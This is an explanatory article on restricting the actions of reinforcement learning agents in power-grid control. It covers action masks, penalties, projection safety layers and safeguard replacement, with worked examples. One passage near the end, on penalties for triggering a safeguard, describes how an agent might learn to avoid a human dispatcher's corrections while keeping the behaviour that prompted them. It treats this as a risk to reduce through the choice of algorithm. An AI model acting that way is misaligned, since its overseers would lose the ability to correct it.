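# Restricting the actions of deep reinforcement learning agents with expert knowledge in critical infrastructure control

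## Why limit what a learning agent may do in a power grid or a transport network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, observes the result and receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Over many attempts, it learns to prefer actions that lead to more reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, so it can handle far more situations than anyone could list in a table. It is best known for beating human champions at Go. Since 2019, the French transmission operator RTE has run competitions in which such agents control a simulated electricity grid, and researchers have tried the same approach on railways and air traffic.

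An agent learns by trial and error, so it will try some bad actions. On a power grid, some actions cause blackouts and most of the others achieve nothing. Engineers therefore restrict the agent, usually by using expert knowledge of the infrastructure. An agent's action space is the full set of actions it can choose from, and a restriction is any rule that removes actions from that set or changes an action before it takes effect.

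### One overloaded line

When a transmission line carries too much current, the metal heats up with the square of the current, expands and sags. If the line sags far enough, it can discharge to the ground or to whatever stands beneath it. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper that explains grids to machine learning researchers, gives this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. It is better to disconnect the line before it sags that far, but its power then shifts to the remaining lines according to their resistance. This may overload another line, which disconnects in turn, in what engineers call a cascading failure.

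On 21 June 2024, two short circuits, both caused by vegetation too close to the lines, set off a series of outages that ended in a partial blackout of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and Croatia, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators. CGES's *ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident*, a notice from Montenegro's grid operator, lists among the causes a cascade of three further lines that tripped because of their overload protection settings, and a failure to detect voltage instability in the region.

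Engineers measure line loading as ρ, the flow on a line divided by the line's limit, so a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. Kelly and colleagues rank the operator's remedies from cheapest to most expensive. The first is line switching, which takes a line out of service or brings it back. The next is bus splitting, which is done inside a substation, the junction where lines, generators and consumers meet. Normally they all connect to one busbar, a common conductor. Moving some of them to a second busbar splits the junction in two and forces the power to take other routes. Redispatch changes the output of power stations, which costs money because the operator doesn't own them. The last resort is to cut off customers. Bus splitting makes up most of the manual interventions by RTE's dispatchers, according to Lerousseau (2021) in *Design and implementation of an environment*, which describes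 the first simulator for the RTE competitions.

The terms of reinforcement learning apply fairly naturally to this situation. The state is what the agent observes at one moment: the flow on every line, production, consumption, and which element is connected to which busbar. An action is one of the remedies, such as splitting the substation at the end of the overloaded line. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action. It assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s, and training adjusts these probabilities. An episode is one continuous run of the grid, which ends when the scheduled period is over or the grid blacks out.

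Someone has to design the reward. A common choice goes back to the scoring rule that Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, describe for the first RTE competition. Each line has a margin M = max(0, 1 − ρ), and the reward at each step is the sum over all lines of 1 − (1 − M)². Relieving a line from 90% to 70% of its limit raises its term from 0.19 to 0.51. Taking an already quiet line from 30% to 10% raises it only from 0.91 to 0.99. So the agent earns most by relieving the lines that are close to trouble. (The formula has an odd blind spot: a line at 101% and a line at 150% both contribute zero.)

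The agent aims to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The method suits grids because it gives weight to these later rewards. A split that relieves the line now may leave the grid poorly configured for the evening peak, and the agent can in principle learn this.

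To learn, the agent must explore by sometimes taking actions whose value it does not yet know. In the simplest form of exploration, the agent picks a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the one it currently rates best.

### Trial and error on a grid

Kelly and colleagues say that an agent cannot interact with the physical grid during training. Exploring on a working grid could melt a high-voltage line and endanger the people underneath it. Lerousseau estimates that replacing a melted line takes several weeks and may cost several million euros.

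The problem is worse because agents need many trials to learn. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) includes simulations on a small grid of 14 substations. The standard agent completed 79% of the test episodes after training for 100,000 decisions. At one decision every five minutes, that training would take almost a year. It would take longer in practice, because the agent acts only when a line is above 95% of its limit.

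The agent has to learn in simulation because it cannot simply copy human dispatchers. RTE records everything its dispatchers do, but Lerousseau explains that the records do not include the reasons, and that many of the actions anticipate problems that never show up in the data.

Training in a simulator avoids endangering the real system, but learning is still inefficient. Marot and colleagues report that in the 2019 competition, overloads appeared on the critical lines about 3% of the time when nobody intervened. They also found that an agent that does nothing performs much better than one that takes "random, and mostly stupid, actions". An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it wrecks the simulated grid early in the episode and collects little experience of what comes later. Doing nothing also fails, however. In van der Sar and colleagues' simulations, the do-nothing agent completed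 no episode and lasted for 21% of the time steps on average. The agent has to learn to leave the grid alone most of the time and to find the right intervention quickly when one is needed, and random exploration is poor practice for both.

### The standard test bed

Nearly all research on this problem uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, and the series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The first competition, in 2019, used a predecessor of Grid2Op and a grid with 14 substations. Later ones used grids with 36 and 118 substations, all derived from standard test networks and none of them a real country's grid. In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) report more than 300 participants in the 2020 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

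The simulation runs in five-minute steps. At each step the agent sees the state and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the new flows. An episode in the 2020 competition covered a week, or 2,016 steps. *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (2024) uses longer episodes of about 28 days, or 8,062 steps.

The simulator's rules are modelled on control-room operation. In the default settings that van der Sar and colleagues use, a line disconnects automatically when it has been overloaded for more than two steps in a row, or immediately if the flow exceeds twice its limit. After an overload disconnects a line, the agent must wait ten steps before reconnecting it. The agent may change only one substation and one line per step, and it cannot change either again until that element's cooldown period ends. If any consumer or generator is disconnected, the simulator treats this as a blackout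 and ends the episode.

Like human operators, the agent can also simulate an action's immediate effect on the current grid before taking it, though without information about future faults or exact future demand. A greedy agent uses this simulation alone, with no learning. It simulates every candidate action one step ahead and takes the best.

In the 2020 competition, the organisers scored each episode on a scale where −100 means an immediate blackout, 0 means matching the do-nothing agent, 80 means reaching the end of the episode, and 100 means also cutting operating costs by a further 20%. The winner averaged 59 on the 36-substation grid and 51 on the 118-substation grid.

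These scores measure only one part of an operator's job, keeping lines within their limits. A real operator must also hold the voltage within a range and balance production against consumption, which Grid2Op does automatically. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections. An agent could score perfectly in the competitions without ever having dealt with any of these problems.

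### The N-1 criterion and the opponent

Besides keeping every line below its limit, grid operators must meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires the elements that remain after a fault to be "capable of accommodating the new operational situation without violating operational security limits". Operators simulate a list of such faults in advance. A grid can therefore have every line below its limit and still be in what the regulation calls an alert state, in which at least one fault on the list would violate those limits even after the available remedies were used.

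The basic rules of Grid2Op do not test for this. Lerousseau left the check out of the earlier simulator because it needed too much computation. Since 2020, some of the competitions have instead used an opponent, a simulated attacker that disconnects lines during the episode. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, in which the opponent disconnected one line about once a day, at random times, for between two and eight hours. It favoured heavily loaded lines.

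An opponent of this kind makes the task harder and more realistic, but surviving its attacks is a less demanding standard than the N-1 criterion. It could attack only ten of the grid's 59 lines, and it tested the loss of each only in the grid states where it happened to strike. Even so, the two best agents of 2021 survived only 16 of the 24 simulated weeks. The organisers expected human operators to remain in charge for the foreseeable future and designed that competition around agents that signal when they need help.

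### How many actions there are

Consider a substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer. Each of the seven elements can go on either of two busbars, which makes 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so only 64 of these differ. In seven of the 64, one busbar holds generators or consumers but no line, which cuts them off from the grid and ends the episode. That leaves 57. In general, a substation with n elements, of which m are not lines, has

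2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

usable arrangements. This is the formula in van der Sar and colleagues' survey. (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that researchers built with grid operators, use a slightly different one and get 55 for the same substation.)

The survey adds up the substations of each test grid, leaving out those with only one possible arrangement:

| Test grid | Lines | Bus-splitting actions | Line-switching actions |
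|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations (sandbox) | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| 36 substations | 59 | 66,810 | 58 |
| 118 substations (2022) | 186 | 72,957 | 178 |

The number of topology actions jumps from 178 to 66,810 on a grid less than three times as large, and the next increase is small, because each extra element roughly doubles the number of arrangements at a substation. Marchesini and colleagues mention that a single substation in the larger grids can have over 65,000 arrangements, so one big substation supplies nearly all of the 36-substation grid's total. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) gives a slightly different total, 66,918, for a grid with the same 59 lines. Van der Sar and colleagues suspect that such differences come from different versions of the simulator.

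An agent that tries one action per step would need 232 days of simulated operation to try each of 66,810 actions once. Even then it would have learned almost nothing useful, because it would have seen each action in only one state, and a split that saves the grid at noon can make it fail at six.

Simulating every candidate action in advance does not scale well either. On the 14-substation grid, the survey's greedy agent needed about 370 milliseconds to compare 133 candidates, while the trained agent needed 2 milliseconds. At the greedy agent's speed, comparing 66,810 candidates would take about three minutes of a five-minute step, and each simulation takes longer on a larger grid. The 2020 competition allowed a total of 30 minutes of computing for all 24 test weeks.

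The 14-substation grid that Marot and colleagues describe has 56 connection points, each with two possible busbars, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible arrangements, or about 70 quadrillion. The agent can change only one substation per step, which limits its options at each step, but it may need several steps in the right order to reach a good arrangement.

### Railways and airspace

Operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control compared their work in a joint workshop. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues found that these operators face similar decisions. They must choose quickly from a very large number of possible actions while dealing with limited capacity and unexpected disruptions. A railway dispatcher who faces a delay can change a train's speed, path or platform, and each change may spread delays to other trains. An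 air traffic supervisor splits and merges sectors of airspace so that traffic stays within what the controllers on duty can handle.

### Three reasons for removing an action

Engineers may take an action away from an agent because the action is impossible, dangerous or useless. These three reasons support quite different claims, but they are easy to confuse because the agent ends up with fewer choices in each case.

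Some actions are impossible or against the rules. For example, the agent cannot reconnect a line that is under maintenance or change a substation that is still in its cooldown. The 2019 competition gave a score of zero for any step in which the agent chose an illegal action. If such actions are removed, the agent does not have to learn the rules by trial and error. Removing them does not lower performance, provided the rule is correct, and does not improve safety, because the simulator would have blocked them anyway.

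Other actions are possible but dangerous. For example, the agent can connect a consumer to a busbar with no line, and the consumer will lose power. Of the three kinds of restriction, only removing dangerous actions is strictly a safety measure. It is also the most demanding, because someone has to know in advance what each action would do. Checking the wiring is enough to identify an isolated consumer, but predicting whether a split will overload a line on the other side of the grid requires calculating the flows. The protection is then only as good as that calculation and its data.

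Most of the remaining actions are useless. Some are duplicates that differ only in the names of the busbars, and others only change parts of the grid far from the overloaded line. Removing these actions can speed up learning, which one can test by comparing agents with and without the restriction. It does not make the agent safe, because an agent with 200 effective actions can still pick the wrong one, which may do more damage than a useless one. The restriction can also make things worse if experts mistakenly remove the action needed to keep the grid running in unusual conditions.

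A finding that an agent with fewer actions kept the simulated grid running longer is evidence about performance, and may well be good evidence, but it does not establish that the agent will avoid any particular disaster. A reader who sees the phrase "safe action space" therefore needs to know which kind of action has been removed. Often both useless and dangerous actions have been. The survey's count of 66,810, for example, already excludes duplicates, which are useless, and arrangements that cut off a consumer or generator, which are dangerous.

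Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the state of the grid. Disconnecting a line lowers the grid's capacity, and Lerousseau reports that dispatchers rarely do it except for maintenance. But it can be sensible when the line has been overloaded for several steps, because otherwise the line would be disconnected automatically and nobody could reconnect it for ten steps. If engineers remove the action from a fixed list, the agent cannot use it in either situation. To forbid it only when it does harm, they need a rule that depends on the current state, such as an action mask, which recomputes the permitted choices at every step, or a shield, which checks each proposed action before it reaches the grid.

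## How is a restriction built into a reinforcement learning algorithm?

The agent's neural network scores the possible actions, and the agent picks one based on these scores. Engineers can intervene before, during or after this choice. They can shorten the list of actions before training starts, or block some of the scores in each state. They can also let the agent choose freely, then replace or correct the action before it reaches the grid. Finally, they can leave the action unchanged and lower the reward when the agent chooses badly.

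Where a restriction is applied matters because learning algorithms rely on assumptions about where the actions came from. A restriction that breaks these assumptions can prevent unsafe actions and still cause the agent to learn the wrong behavior.

### A shorter list of actions

The simplest restriction is a reduced action set, a fixed list that engineers draw up before training. The network has one output per action, and the program looks up the chosen output in a table to find which substation to split and how. Nothing else in the learning algorithm changes. A shorter list also makes the network smaller. If the last hidden layer has 128 units, the final layer needs 25,600 weights to score 200 actions, compared with about 8.6 million to score all 66,810 bus-splitting actions of the 36-substation grid.

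The drawback is that an omitted action is unavailable in every state, and engineers who want to add it later must add an output with untrained weights. How they choose the list therefore matters a lot, whether they rely on operators' experience or simulate the candidate actions beforehand.

### Masking the scores

An action mask, which changes with the state, works on the network's scores. In an unrestricted agent, the network gives each action i a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

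π(aᵢ|s) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax takes their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first action would change a substation that is still in its cooldown, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, so the probabilities become 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The second action is still 2.72 times as likely as the third.

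The mask also changes what the agent learns. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, raises the logarithm of the probability of each action taken, in proportion to the rewards that followed. The derivative of log π(aₖ|s) with respect to the score zᵢ is 1 − π(aᵢ|s) if i is the action taken, and −π(aᵢ|s) otherwise. If the agent takes the second action and earns a total reward of 1, the three scores receive adjustments of −0.67, +0.76 and −0.09 without the mask, and 0, +0.27 and −0.27 with it. The first adjustment is zero with the mask because the mask replaces z₁ with a constant, so changing z₁ would not change any probability.

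The policy gradient theorem still applies when a mask restricts the agent's actions. It guarantees that the adjustments to the network's weights point towards higher expected reward on average, provided that the action probabilities are a differentiable function of those weights. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that masked probabilities meet this condition. In any state, the mask either leaves an action's score as it is or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked probabilities therefore form a policy, and the gradient computed from them is the correct gradient for that policy.

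The proof only covers programs that use the masked probabilities throughout. A programmer can easily write one that samples an action from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the original ones, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In the example, naive masking would lower the first action's score by 0.67, although the agent could not have taken that action.

### Penalties as the soft alternative

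Instead of blocking an action, engineers can make it unattractive. If c(s,a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, such as 1 for an overload and 0 otherwise, the agent can learn from the penalised reward

r(s,a) − λc(s,a)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. By the definition used here, a penalty is not a restriction at all, since every action remains available.

The weight λ is hard to set by hand. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to automate it. The engineer sets a limit d on the expected total cost, and the algorithm raises λ while the cost exceeds d and lowers it when the cost is below d. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that overloads one line in every twentieth episode meets a limit of 0.05 overloads per episode. The best policy under such a limit may have to choose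 at random between a safer and a riskier action so that its average cost equals d. A requirement that must hold at every step is stricter, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce it with an external mechanism.

Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masks in µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which the agent sends workers to harvest resources. At each step, the agent selects a square and gives a command to the unit on it. Most squares are invalid choices because they are empty or hold a unit the agent doesn't control. A random selection is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy moves in one update. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode) over four training runs. For penalties, it shows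 the best of the four settings tested.

| Map size | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked on the smallest map and failed on all the others. On the 10 × 10 map, the agents with penalties took between 1.6% and 3.4% of their training to find a first reward, while the masked agents took 0.05%. The penalties did teach the agents to avoid invalid selections. With the heaviest penalty on that map, the agents made no invalid selections but also harvested nothing. An agent controlling a power grid could fail in a similar way, because it can avoid most penalties by leaving everything as it is.

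Despite its faulty gradient, naive masking matched or beat correct masking on the three smaller maps, and on the smallest map the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But on the largest map, naive masking needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking, and its policy changed much more abruptly between updates.

### Why an unmasked agent gives up on rare actions

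Agents without masks struggle partly because they waste attempts on invalid actions. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found another reason in dungeon games, where the command to descend works only on a staircase. Every attempt to descend in a corridor fails and lowers the command's score. The network uses mostly the same weights for all states, so the score also falls for staircases that the agent has not reached yet. By the time the agent reaches one, it has almost stopped trying to descend.

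Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for policies whose scores are linear in a shared set of features. If the features of the first state where the action works resemble those of the states already visited, the action's probability there is at most e⁻ᴷ/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression accumulated so far. They measured the same decline in deep networks. In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending while on a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. A mask prevents this because the descend command's score receives no gradient in the corridors. Grids also have rare actions, such as reconnecting a line, which is possible only after something has disconnected it.

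The unmasked agents in Craftax eventually recovered. The strongest finished with a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the same design with a mask. The mask mostly saved time in Craftax, whereas in µRTS it determined whether the agent learned anything. Training length may explain some of the difference, since Huang and Ontañón trained for 500,000 steps in µRTS, while in Craftax the probability of descending stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames.

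### Taking the mask away

A mask that exists in the simulator may not be available on the real system. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask and then tested them without it (last column of the µRTS table). Returns fell by a sixth on the smallest map and by more than half on the two largest. On the largest map, the agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón still found the result fairly encouraging, since the agents did something useful, and on every map but the smallest they did far better than agents trained with penalties.

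Zabounidis and colleagues got a much worse result. In Craftax, agents that had scored between 30 and 46 with the mask fell to −0.9 without it, with all three network designs. This happened because masked actions get zero gradient, so the network never learns when they are possible. Once the mask is gone, their untrained scores compete with the trained scores of other actions. The µRTS agents may have done better because their mask covered only the choice of unit and target, so they had to learn the rest of the rules.

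As a remedy, Zabounidis and colleagues added outputs to the network that predict which actions are valid. They trained the agent with the true mask, then replaced the mask with these predictions. The best version scored 43.2 with predicted masks and 48.8 with true ones. That is about as good as training without a mask, but it avoids the long period when the agent hardly ever tries the rare actions.

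For a grid operator, it is simpler to keep the true mask running. This takes little computation if the mask only checks cooldowns and maintenance schedules, which the operator already knows, but more if it has to calculate the flows for every candidate action. A predicted mask would be faster but sometimes wrong. Its errors are tolerable when they let through an impossible action, which the system would block anyway, but much less so when they let through a dangerous one.

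### The same rule in Q-learning

Many agents learn values instead of probabilities. In Q-learning, the network estimates Q(s,a), the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest value. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the target

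r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state.

A mask limits the agent's choice to permitted actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest value. It is easier to overlook that the learning target needs the same restriction. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) specify in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the maximum in the target must also be taken over permitted actions only. Otherwise the agent values a state for an action it will never be allowed to take.

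*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) shows how an agent can do worse when the restriction applies only to its choice of action and not to the learning target. In its example, the agent can take an upper or a lower path from the starting state. The upper path leads to a junction with two routes, one worth 3 that passes through an unsafe state and a safe one worth 1. The lower path is worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper path at 3, so the agent takes it. If engineers check for safety only when the agent chooses its action, it still goes to the junction, where it can't take the unsafe route and gets 1. If the maximum in the target leaves out the unsafe route, the agent values the upper path at 1, takes the lower path and gets 2. On a power grid, the junction could be a busbar arrangement that helps only if the agent can next change a certain substation, which is still in its cooldown.

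Another reason to restrict the maximum is that an agent that never tries forbidden actions gets no data to correct the network's estimates of their values. If forbidden actions are included, the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high, and the error spreads to earlier states.

### Correcting a continuous action

In redispatch, the agent chooses how many megawatts to add or remove at each power station, so there is no list of actions to shorten or mask. Engineers can instead use projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

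Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, attached such a correction to the end of the policy network and called it a safety layer. Let μ be the action that the network proposes, with one entry per power station. Let c be the current value of the quantity to be limited, such as the loading of a line, and C its limit. The method assumes that an action a has a linear effect over one step:

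new value ≈ c + g·a

Each entry of g is the change in loading per megawatt at one station. These sensitivities depend on the state, and a small neural network learns them from recorded data. The safety layer then solves

minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If the proposal respects the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the nearest permitted action lies exactly on the limit. To find it, write the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

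½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c + g·a − C)

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = μ − λg, so the shortest way back to the limit runs along g. Inserting this into c + g·a = C gives

λ = (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. If it is negative, the proposed action is predicted to stay within the limit, and the layer sets λ to zero. Because the problem is convex, the result is the best possible correction, and computing it takes only a few lines of code.

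Suppose an agent can raise the output of two power stations while other stations adjust to keep supply equal to demand. The line is at 0.90 of its limit. Each extra megawatt raises the line's loading by 0.02 at the first station and by 0.01 at the second. The agent proposes 10 MW at each, which would bring the line to 1.20. The excess is 0.20 and g·g is 0.0005, so λ is 400. The layer cuts the proposed increase by 8 MW at the first station and 4 MW at the second. The corrected action is (2, 6), which brings the line to 1.00.

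This formula relies on Dalal and colleagues' assumption that no more than one limit is binding. When there are several limits, they apply the correction with the largest λ. The assumption is reasonable for a ball that approaches one wall at a time, but on a stressed grid, several lines may be close to their limits at once, and relieving one can overload another. The layer would then need a numerical solver.

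Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Agents with the layer committed no violations in any of the ten training runs per task. Agents that were instead penalized for coming close to a wall committed violations in a significant share of episodes, at all six distances tested as the starting point for the penalty. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target. These results are better evidence against relying on penalties to prevent dangerous actions than the µRTS results, because an invalid command in µRTS did no harm.

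The count of zero violations excludes a preparatory phase of 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which supplied the data for g and in which an episode could end with a violation. The count was also obtained with a layer that started correcting actions some distance from the wall, to allow for inertia. Because g is a learned estimate, the absence of violations in these experiments on four simple tasks does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

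### What projection hides from the agent

If the agent in the example had proposed (22, 16) instead of (10, 10), the predicted loading would have been 1.50 and λ would have been 1,000, but the corrected action would still have been (2, 6). The agent receives the same reward for both proposals, so it gets no signal that (22, 16) was much further from the corrected action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

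Projecting a proposed action onto the permitted region can disrupt learning in two ways. If the programmer treats the projection as part of the environment, the critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is, learns that all proposals corrected to the same action are equally good. Its estimate then gives the agent no gradient to follow back to the permitted region. If the programmer instead treats the projection as part of the policy and differentiates through it, part of the learning signal can disappear. For the safety layer, the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposal is I − ggᵀ/(g·g), where I is the identity matrix and g is the gradient of the constraint with respect to the action. Multiplying this derivative by g gives zero, which removes the part of the learning signal that points along g.

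*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) points out that if the learning algorithm ignores the projection, the corrected policy is safe by construction but not necessarily optimal.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same in both designs. For some algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution, the individual updates are also identical. The designs differ for algorithms that output a single action per state. In simulated control tasks, aliasing was more harmful when the projection was part of the policy. A critic's errors may help here, since an imperfect estimate is rarely completely flat.

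The standard remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the proposed and the corrected action. In the example, that distance is 80 for (10, 10) and 500 for (22, 16), so the agent can learn which proposal was closer. The projection already keeps the agent safe, so the penalty only has to restore the lost information. Markgraf and colleagues found that, with remedies of this kind, projection within the policy could match or outperform projection in the environment.

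### Masks for continuous actions

A mask for continuous actions limits the agent's choice to the permitted region from the start. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces three such masks for convex regions, which have no dents or holes.

The ray mask shrinks the whole action space into the permitted region. It draws a ray from the region's centre m through the proposed action a and moves the action towards the centre:

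permitted action = m + (d₁/d₂)(a − m)

Here d₁ is the distance along the ray from the centre to the edge of the permitted region, and d₂ is the distance to the edge of the full action space. If d₁ is 2 MW and d₂ is 10 MW, a proposal 5 MW from the centre is moved to 1 MW from the centre. Unlike projection, the ray mask also moves proposals that were already permitted, but it always maps different proposals to different actions, so there is no aliasing. Stolz and colleagues show that the usual policy gradient formula still applies.

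With the generator mask, the agent chooses a vector β, which determines the action m + Gβ. Each column of the matrix G is a direction, and the entries of β set how far to go in each. The permitted actions must form a zonotope, the set of all points m + Gβ where every entry of β lies between −1 and 1, so any β within these bounds gives a permitted action. If the agent draws β from a normal distribution, the action also follows a normal distribution, which Stolz and colleagues use to derive the gradient. G usually has more columns than the action has dimensions, so different values of β can produce the same action.

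The distributional mask is the method most similar to the masked softmax. It sets the probability density to zero outside the permitted region and scales it up inside. The scaling factor has no simple formula in several dimensions, so the program draws its actions by a random walk within the region. It also treats the scaling factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, which is an approximation.

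Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks. In the first, the agent steers around an obstacle to a goal. In the next two, it stabilises a quadrotor drone in two or three dimensions. In the last, it makes a two-legged robot walk without exceeding a limit on total power. They compared the masks with an unrestricted agent and with random replacement, which swaps each forbidden action for a random permitted one. The table shows average returns after training, over ten runs. Reward scales differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

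| Task | Permitted share of action space | Unrestricted | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| 2D quadrotor | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| 3D quadrotor | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | not tested |

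Every mask beat the unrestricted agent on every task where it was tested. Masks also did much better than random replacement on the obstacle and walking tasks, but replacement did about as well on the quadrotor tasks. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues conclude that masks seem to have the advantage when the permitted share is not too small. On the walking task, however, the permitted share was the smallest and masks still had a very large advantage. Results on that task also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 993 for the ray mask.

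The unrestricted walking agent failed because the simulator ended the episode whenever the agent exceeded the power limit, and more than 92% of the possible actions did so. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, standard PPO scored slightly higher than the ray mask, but almost all of its actions would have broken the limit.

On the walking task, the generator mask multiplied the computing time by 1.6 and the ray mask by 2.7. The distributional mask would have multiplied it by about 170, so it has no result on that task. All three masks also require someone to work out the permitted region first, and to do so for every state if the region changes between states. They cannot handle a region made of separate pieces. Such a region could arise on a power grid if small and large changes in output are safe but a moderate change is dangerous.

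### Credit for an action that was not carried out

Masking requires knowing all the permitted actions in advance, which is not always practical. With replacement, a safeguard checks only the action the agent proposes and, if that action fails, carries out another. The substitute may be a random permitted action or a fixed fallback, such as leaving the grid unchanged.

Suppose the agent proposes to split substation A, but the safeguard splits substation B instead and the overload disappears. The agent then receives a good reward for an action it did not propose. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step for training.

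When the safeguard replaces the agent's proposal to split A with splitting B, the program can record the step in four ways. It can record the proposal with the reward, which teaches the agent that proposing to split A leads to good results. This is true as long as the safeguard is in place. It can instead record the action carried out, which describes the grid accurately. However, PPO and similar algorithms assume that recorded actions come from the agent's current policy, which might almost never choose to split B. Q-learning does not make this assumption, so it can use such records. The program can also record the proposal with a penalty for triggering the safeguard, or record both the penalised proposal and the action carried out.

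In simulated tests on a quadrotor, recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best for both replacement and projection. Recording the action carried out helped with projection but made replacement worse. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because a replacement usually differs more from the proposed action than a projected action does.

A penalty for triggering the safeguard gives the agent a reason to avoid being corrected. This seems desirable if the safeguard is a flow calculation, but it is more worrying if the safeguard is a human dispatcher, since the agent might find ways to avoid the dispatcher's intervention without giving up the behaviour that prompted it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what common algorithms learn in the long run when something changes their actions. Some ignore the changes, while others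 learn, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that would lower their reward. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of an agent learning to get around its supervisor by choosing a suitable algorithm.

### Learning from rejections

Sometimes the safeguard rejects the action and nothing happens. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, mention power grids among the systems that already have such safety mechanisms. Rejections provide useful information, but standard Q-learning uses it poorly.

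An agent can keep proposing a rejected action because of how that action's value is updated. After a rejection, the reward is zero and the state is unchanged, so the update target for the rejected action becomes γ max Q(s,a′), or γ times the value of the best action in the same state. With γ = 0.99, if the best action is worth 1, the rejected action ends up at 0.99, and the agent ranks it above a permitted action worth 0.9. The problem could be worse on a real grid, where a rejected action amounts to doing nothing. Doing nothing is the right decision most of the time, so the agent has little incentive to stop proposing forbidden actions.

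Seurin and colleagues added a second term to the training objective that pushes the value of a rejected action below the value of every permitted action in the same state, by a margin of 0.1 in their experiments. Applying this term requires identifying the permitted actions, but each step shows only whether the action the agent tried was permitted. They therefore trained a separate network on past acceptances and rejections to predict which actions are permitted. No expert has to write down the rules for the agent, as long as something in the system enforces them.

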